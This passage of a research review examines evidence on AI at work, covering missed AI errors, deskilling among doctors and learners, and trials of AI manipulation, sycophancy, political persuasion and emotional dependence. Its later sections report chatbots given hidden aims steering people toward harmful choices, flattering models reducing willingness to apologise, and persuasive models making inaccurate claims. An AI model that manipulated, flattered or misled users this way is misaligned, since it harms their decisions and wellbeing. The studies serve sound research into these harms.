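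These comparisons are not randomized, and they probably exaggerate the damage. Wang and colleagues matched each chat to a control-group chat with similar characteristics, such as the customer's history and the type of request. But the AI chats in this category all involved a frustrated customer, while the matched chats included many that went smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as angry with a person. A fairer test would randomize how early the algorithm calls in a worker.

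In 35% of the agent's chats, neither the algorithm nor the worker stepped in. Customers in these chats were no more likely to return with the same problem than those in matched chats, yet their ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the AI communicated. If so, supervisors who looked only for unsolved problems would not have noticed anything wrong.

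### Do exercises predict what people do at work?

Vignette studies can greatly overstate the average damage from AI errors because they usually contain far more errors than real use. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial's error group contained an error, compared with 7.8% of the Kenyan visits. If a wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points, as estimated above, the average loss is 14 points when half the recommendations are wrong, but only about 2 points when 7.8% are.

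It may also understate the damage from each error, because people who see a mistake in every second case have a reason to stay alert, while those who rarely see one may stop checking. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. An AI's own mistakes probably occur more often in unusual or poorly documented cases, where the person checking is also more likely to be wrong. Researchers could measure how often people catch errors in live work by planting some there, provided they can prevent harm.

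Exercises probably give results that are too favorable because doctors face less time pressure than they do at work. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other patients waiting. But doctors at work can also ask the patient another question, order a test or see how a treatment works, which a written case doesn't allow. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models for diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than support during a consultation.

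An hour-long exercise also leaves little time for habits to form. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that tried to make them form faster. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

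Months of good advice might increase people's reliance on an AI even more than ten correct suggestions, but experience with an AI can also reduce reliance. Kenyan officers told researchers they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit local conditions, for example when it suggested a medicine their clinic didn't have. That may be one reason they ignored so much of its good advice.

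The choice of participants also matters. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise. Even among health workers, results vary widely. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment.

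Accountability could make people more or less likely to correct an AI's mistakes. Someone responsible for a real patient has more reason to check the AI's advice than someone working through a written case. But a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may have more to explain than one who followed it. Pay can matter too. Workers at Alibaba had a financial reason to give the AI's chats less attention, because they earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, while their pay for the kind of chats the AI could handle depended only on the number of chats.

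In studies of people with real responsibilities, deference to AI was not always strong. Judges followed a risk score's recommendation only slightly more often when they could see it, and health workers in Nigeria rejected most of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

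## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI helps?

People often do worse on their own right after working with AI, mainly when they let it do the work for them. Whether AI also erodes skills that professionals already have is much less certain. The best-known evidence is a study in which Polish doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in fewer patients than before they started using it, but the study was observational. Participants in the randomized experiments described below had AI for 35 minutes at most, and they mainly learned less or gave up sooner.

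### Three explanations for a lower score

Suppose people who have been working with an AI lose access to it and then solve 60% of a set of problems, while a control group that never had the AI solves 75%. There are at least three possible explanations:

- They have lost a skill (deskilling). They used to solve 75% and no longer can, however hard they try.
- They never gained the skill (failure of skill formation). Both groups started at 60%, but only the control group got enough practice to reach 75%.
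- They are making less effort. They could still solve 75%, but they pay less attention or give up sooner.

The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who has lost a skill needs retraining, while someone who is not trying as hard may only need a reason to try. Testing people before they start using the AI helps to distinguish a lost skill from one they never had. Paying them for correct answers in the final test helps to show whether effort is the problem. None of the studies below did both.

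### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools analyze the video during the examination and mark suspected growths on the screen.

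*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a randomized trial. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study included 19 doctors with an average of 28 years' experience, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

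| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| About three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months afterward, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months afterward, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result, a drop of 6.0 percentage points in colonoscopies performed without AI (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), is unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison, even though the centers were taking part in a randomized trial.

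### Objections to the Polish study

The patients seen after the AI arrived were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex, but they divided age into only two groups, so the adjustment was the same for patients aged 61 and 80. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, thinks other differences between the patients probably also affected the result.

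The doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, but the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

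A loss of unaided skill alone also does not easily explain the detection rate with AI on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the same tool increased detection by about 20%, which would have raised the original rate from 28.4% to about 34%. The rate with AI was 25.3%, slightly below the original, although chance could explain that difference. A change in patients or workload would reduce detection whether the AI was on or off, but so would a general decline in attention, so the low rate does not establish the cause.

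Two other measures add little evidence for or against a real loss of skill. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with such a loss. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, but it missed statistical significance because the measure is noisier. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of almost half.

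Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also note that the rate fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean. In a reply to letters about the study, three of them say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. In the months analyzed, each did an average of about 39 diagnostic colonoscopies with AI and 34 without it. That seems unlikely to make someone with decades of experience forget how to recognize an adenoma. It seems more likely that they looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when it is off.

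In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favorable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This would be harmful only if the AI were unavailable or wrong and the doctors had not kept up the skills to manage without it. The study did not measure these other tasks, so it cannot show whether doctors got better at them.

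### Does the AI help doctors find more growths?

If AI made doctors less careful, they could also do worse while using it. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month, non-randomized trial of a similar tool in routine practice at a Stanford outpatient unit. The trial found no benefit. The detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% before. After accounting for changes at five other sites without AI, the odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.56.

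Randomized trials have had mixed results. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 of them in which the average detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. But *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomized trial that analyzed 497 patients in Europe and Canada, found almost no difference (38.4% versus 37.7%).

One explanation for the null results is that these tools add little to what experienced doctors see. Another, which Ladabaum and colleagues call the most concerning, is that the AI does spot growths, but doctors feel safe and unconsciously expose less of the bowel to the camera. The benefit and the harm would then cancel out, and a trial that recorded only the detection rate would show no effect.

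In the Polish study, a comparison of only the days with and without AI after its introduction would have shown that AI raised the detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI was introduced. If using AI made the doctors worse on the days without it, this harm would appear as a benefit in a randomized trial with the same doctors in both arms. Contamination usually makes the arms more alike, but here it would make the AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefit in earlier randomized trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in those trials' control groups had been using AI.

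### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimeters or more.

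| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations, neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

This is mildly reassuring, but it does not contradict the Polish result. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors' change from before to after was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

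The study also had no control group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors' examinations before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average. These doctors might have been expected to improve in that time, so an unchanged rate could mean that AI did no harm or that it slowed their learning. A three-year observational study with the same weakness also found no decline in detection without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this finding a reassuring signal.

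Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, any decline might be temporary, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of ability.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of comparing different periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three such experiments. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, and about half could ask GPT-5 for help. In the fractions experiments, the AI already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.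 Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

The table shows the results for these final problems, after exclusions that left 1,060 participants.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

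All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet this cutoff without knowing any mathematics. As a result, they excluded 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (95% interval roughly 1 to 12).

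These results are unlikely to show deskilling, since adults don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The control group had more practice, which may have refreshed what they learned at school. Effort also seems to matter, because the gap in the first experiment is smaller when skipped problems are left out. Participants who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 82% in the control group. But this comparison doesn't cleanly separate effort from ability, because people may skip a problem when they see they can't solve it.

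Participants also had little reason to persist. They received a few dollars however well they did, and skipping let them finish sooner. Someone whose grade or job depends on the result might try harder. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers makes unaided work feel harder. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Those who had asked for answers also skipped more problems (13% versus 5%).

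This comparison is not randomized, because participants chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. The AI is unlikely to have caused that difference, since they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The first test did not reveal this, perhaps because it had only three easy problems. Similar hidden differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

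### Programmers learning something new

A failure to learn a skill is easier to identify when nobody has the skill at the start. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

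The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could be small or very large. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned from fixing its errors. If so, people who use a tool that prevents errors may not learn how to find them.

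Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the AI.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
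| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who tried to understand the code, even when the AI had written it for them, did much better than those who left the thinking to the AI. This fits the pattern among students, who did worse on exams when they had used a chatbot to get answers. But each group was tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers already.

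The study's conditions may also have made the harm larger than it would be at work. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Shen and Tamkin nevertheless expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that write code with less input from the user.

The researchers also had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite a warning. For the main study, they used a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

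### From minutes to months

These exposures are short compared with ordinary use at work. Someone who uses AI for two hours every working day reaches about 250 hours in six months. That is more than 400 times as long as Shen and Tamkin's participants had, and about 1,500 times the roughly ten minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The effects could grow with use, as Liu and colleagues fear, or fade as people notice the gaps in their knowledge and change how they use the tool. Neither team retested participants later, so the experiments don't show whether the effects last even a day.

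Older technologies that took over part of a task didn't always weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But they also cite research showing that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual flying skills fairly well but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A language model may be more like an autopilot than a calculator, because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

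The studies in Poland and Norway followed doctors for months but did not randomize which of them worked with AI, and the experiments that did randomize who had AI lasted only about an hour. To measure deskilling convincingly, researchers would have to randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for months, then test both groups without it.

### Could a better AI checker leave people less prepared?

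Even when no one is lazy or careless, an organization may let a skill decline because maintaining it no longer seems worthwhile. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen when people and an automatic checker look for errors together. The figures below come from simulations with assumed values, not from measurements of real organizations.

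In the model, the ability to tell errors from correct work depends on how much information the people and the checker have between them:

*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

Here *d′* is a standard measure of how well someone can distinguish two things, and 0.25 is the contribution from what untrained people can detect. *K* is the skill people have gained from practice and training, and *G* is the information from the checker, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The share of errors caught is Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to wrongly flagging 5% of correct work.

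Skill fades unless the organization pays for practice and training. It decides how much to spend by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors, including those it would miss when the checker is down.

| Quality of the checker (*G*) | Skill kept (*K*) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
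| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails after a long period of working well. Human skill adds so little while the checker is available that the organization stops paying for routine practice. Starting from a skill level of 0.48, one extra unit of skill would raise the share of errors caught by about 10 percentage points with the weakest checker, but by only 0.2 points with the best one.

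This may not be a mistake, because the organization in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of missed errors. Over a long period, including the roughly one-fifth of the time when the checker is down, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During the failures, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. An organization that cares mainly about average performance may accept this, but one that has to prevent a disaster during a failure may not.

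In the model, retraining closes most of the gap but takes time. Gan and Gan give the example of an organization that loses 10% of its skill each period and needs four periods before new training takes effect. To stay above its minimum skill level during that time, it must start about 37% above that level. Accepting more false alarms is quicker. If the organization with the best checker lets the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during a failure, it immediately catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, but people have to investigate much more correct work.

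Some evidence suggests that unaided performance depends on recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual landing performance better than total flight experience did. But this does not show that organizations cut back on practice when their automatic checkers improve, which is the model's central claim. The model's result could also differ where expertise helps people use the checker's output, because a better checker might then make that expertise more valuable.

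## Can trials detect manipulation, flattery and emotional dependence?

Trials can detect all three, but only if researchers measure outcomes other than user satisfaction. In randomized experiments, chatbots with hidden aims led people to make worse choices, flattering chatbots made them more confident that they were right, and warm chatbots left them sadder when conversations ended. Most of these effects were on ratings and stated intentions, and none of the trials described here followed people for longer than about a month.

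### Why satisfaction is the wrong endpoint

A trial can use a test to show that people have lost a skill, but there is no such test for manipulation. Someone a chatbot has manipulated may feel that it served them well.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, showed this in a vignette study with 233 people. Participants rated four options for a hypothetical decision, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. One option was best and the other three were harmful. Participants then talked to a chatbot and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden aim of steering them toward a harmful option, or one with the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

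| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional: found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

A hidden aim at least doubled the rate of harmful switches, yet over three-quarters of the people in every group found their chatbot helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot was also given the tactics. The tactics seem to have made the ulterior motive easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective.

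Even when the neutral chatbot was trying to help, 28.3% of financial decisions moved to a harmful option. In a study that tested only chatbots with a hidden aim, all the switches would have appeared to result from that aim. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3%, but only the lower number fits the effect sizes in the results section.

The difference between the groups is large, but each had only about 40 people. Participants had nothing at stake and gave their second ratings right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with their own money or whether they later changed their minds back.

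### What to measure instead

Several other endpoints can reveal harm even when users are satisfied:

- Choices that go against goals the person stated beforehand. For example, people who said they wanted to pay off a debt might spend more after using a shopping chatbot than similar people who used a neutral one.
- Beliefs that researchers can check against facts.
- Regret some weeks later, preferably after the researchers have explained what the chatbot was trying to do.
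- Contact with other people, including how much time users spend with friends and whether they still ask them for advice.

Abandoned goals and regret are both imperfect measures of manipulation. People abandon goals for good reasons, and they regret sensible decisions that turn out badly. A randomized comparison deals with both of these problems, but it doesn't help when people never discover the manipulation and so may have no regrets. Regret is therefore a weak endpoint unless people learn what happened.

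Researchers can also examine the techniques a chatbot uses to influence people. In experiments on harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured efficacy (how much the AI changed beliefs and behavior) and propensity (how often it used manipulative techniques). They tested conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and attached real stakes to some of the participants' decisions. Measuring both is useful because a model may use manipulative techniques without changing people's minds, or may change their minds with good arguments.

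Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between particular techniques and changes in participants. These links are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomized groups, because the techniques a model uses may depend on what the participant writes. For example, a model might flatter people who already seem to agree with it, which would make flattery appear more persuasive than it is.

### Flattery

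Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested its effects in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how people who received flattery differed from those who did not, on scales from 1 to 7.

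| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing or changing one's behavior. Participants rated the quality of the flattering responses about 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who tested both versions and kept the higher-rated one would therefore have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologize.

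The comparison has two limitations. In the first experiment, the other AI told people they were wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism making them humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. The researchers also asked about intentions immediately afterward, whereas a follow-up could have asked whether participants had contacted the other person, and perhaps asked that person too.

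The version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, so the flattering chatbot was not unrealistically extreme.

To separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism, researchers need a neutral AI for comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often when they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

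Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. This difference of 0.2 SD is small but statistically significant. The sycophantic group was also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask close friends and family. But they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

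A gap in satisfaction between two AI arms does not show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The control arm, which had no AI, could help settle this, but its participants only filled in surveys at the start and end. In the AI arms, 15.7% of people did not complete all the conversations, while 10% of the control arm did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition, but their test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, presumably the AI arms, so the test provides little reassurance about comparisons with the control arm.

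In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Offering users a choice of styles is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

### Political persuasion and false claims

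In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured changes in political opinions and also checked whether the AI's claims were accurate, because good arguments change opinions too. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

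The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared would be the main danger, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.

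The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, and fewer than ten under other instructions. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Someone who hears 25 claims in that time has little chance to check them and may leave feeling well informed.

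Checking the accuracy of a model's claims doesn't establish whether participants believed them. Researchers could also quiz participants on the claims, then correct the false ones and see whether opinions move back. If they do, the false claims probably caused at least part of the original change in opinion.

A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The influence lasted longer than a passing mood would, but an estimate made on the same day would be more than double the lasting effect.

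### Four weeks with a chatbot

Emotional dependence takes longer to develop than a change of opinion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

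The most worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues randomized the kind of conversation, not its length, so loneliness may have caused the longer use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then felt lonelier and used ChatGPT more.

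The differences between the randomized conditions were small. At equal daily use, people assigned the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. Those assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on a four-point scale of loneliness than those free to choose their topics, but were slightly less dependent.

Even these comparisons are not fully randomized, because they adjust for daily use, which the assigned condition affected. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, adjusting for use removes that harm from the estimate. Comparing everyone in each arm without that adjustment would include it.

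The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it, because every arm used a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole group, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Liking it less but missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the AI's warmth much more precisely. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user as a friend would. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could make the model warmer or colder and give people different "doses", from −1 to +1, much as a drug trial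 does.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal or political topics and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation.

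Attachment, however, grew over the month. Sadness about conversations ending increased in all groups, and more steeply with the warm versions. On average, people with a warm version scored 6 points higher on this measure than those with a cold one, and they expressed more interest in future AI companionship. A one-day trial would have measured the warm AI's appeal at its highest and missed the growing attachment.

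People miss good friends too, so sadness at parting is not necessarily harmful. Kirk and colleagues were concerned because attachment grew without any benefit to well-being. The warm versions had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95% interval of ±0.05 SD. Unlike most null results in this field, this one is precise enough to rule out even a modest average benefit or harm over four weeks. It is less informative about unusually vulnerable people, whose outcomes could differ from the average.

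Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they liked the conversations less over time but grew sadder about ending them. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The evidence for this estimate is fairly weak because it comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, or about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test.

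To avoid relying only on what people said about their feelings, the researchers also gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But people often said goodbye to the coldest version too, and overall there was no significant difference between the warm and cold versions. A goodbye might express attachment, politeness or curiosity, so behavioral measures are not necessarily easier to interpret than self-reports.

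In a second study, 1,506 people had one conversation with the AI and returned a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half those of people who had talked to the AI for a month. This fits the idea that attachment grows with use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. To test the effect of heavy use directly, they would have to randomize how much each person used the AI.

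### When people follow personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also took part in Kirk's trial, tested how often people act on an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

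That is a large influence for one conversation, although the finding relies on participants' own reports. Participants were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than trivial advice. The advice-following rate does not measure harm, because following good advice is sensible. The researchers also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one such message. Because of the filter, the trial cannot show what happens when people receive bad advice.

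Talking about personal problems left people feeling slightly worse than talking about hobbies, by 0.09 on the study's well-being scale, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Around 6% to 8% of participants had new or clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in all groups. Without a comparison group, some of these cases could easily have been mistaken for harm from AI advice. However, everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how many would have become worse without one.

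*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial by Google DeepMind, tested relationship advice from an AI on 992 people, who talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The AI either knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier conversations, or had a profile based on a long survey. People felt closer to the AI each day, but equally so in all three groups. At the end, neither kind of personalization had made them significantly more likely to regret what they had shared or decided, or to accept impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.

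Self-reports can miss a change in behavior. People in the three arms reported disclosing similar amounts about themselves, but when the researchers counted disclosures in the conversations, the number rose faster in the arm where the AI had a memory. This result needs confirmation because it came from one of many additional analyses, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

People in two of the arms also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose AI had a survey profile did not show this decline, and afterward they were significantly more comfortable asking experts than people in the arm without personalization. The differences between arms come from a randomized comparison, but the decline comes from comparing people's answers before and after. The trial had no arm without AI, so it can't rule out that answering the same questions twice caused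 the decline. About 10% of those who completed the first day dropped out before the end, at similar rates in each arm. The last survey came on the fifth day, so regret had little time to develop.

### Would the effects be smaller in ordinary life?

Skeptics argue that these experiments exaggerate AI's influence because researchers pay people to engage with it. Hackenburg's participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and most stayed longer, but they had still signed up for a study. In ordinary life, many people would never start a political conversation with a chatbot. If such a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only 2% of voters have one, the average shift among all voters is 0.2 points. Friends, news reports and opposing campaigns may then reduce it further.

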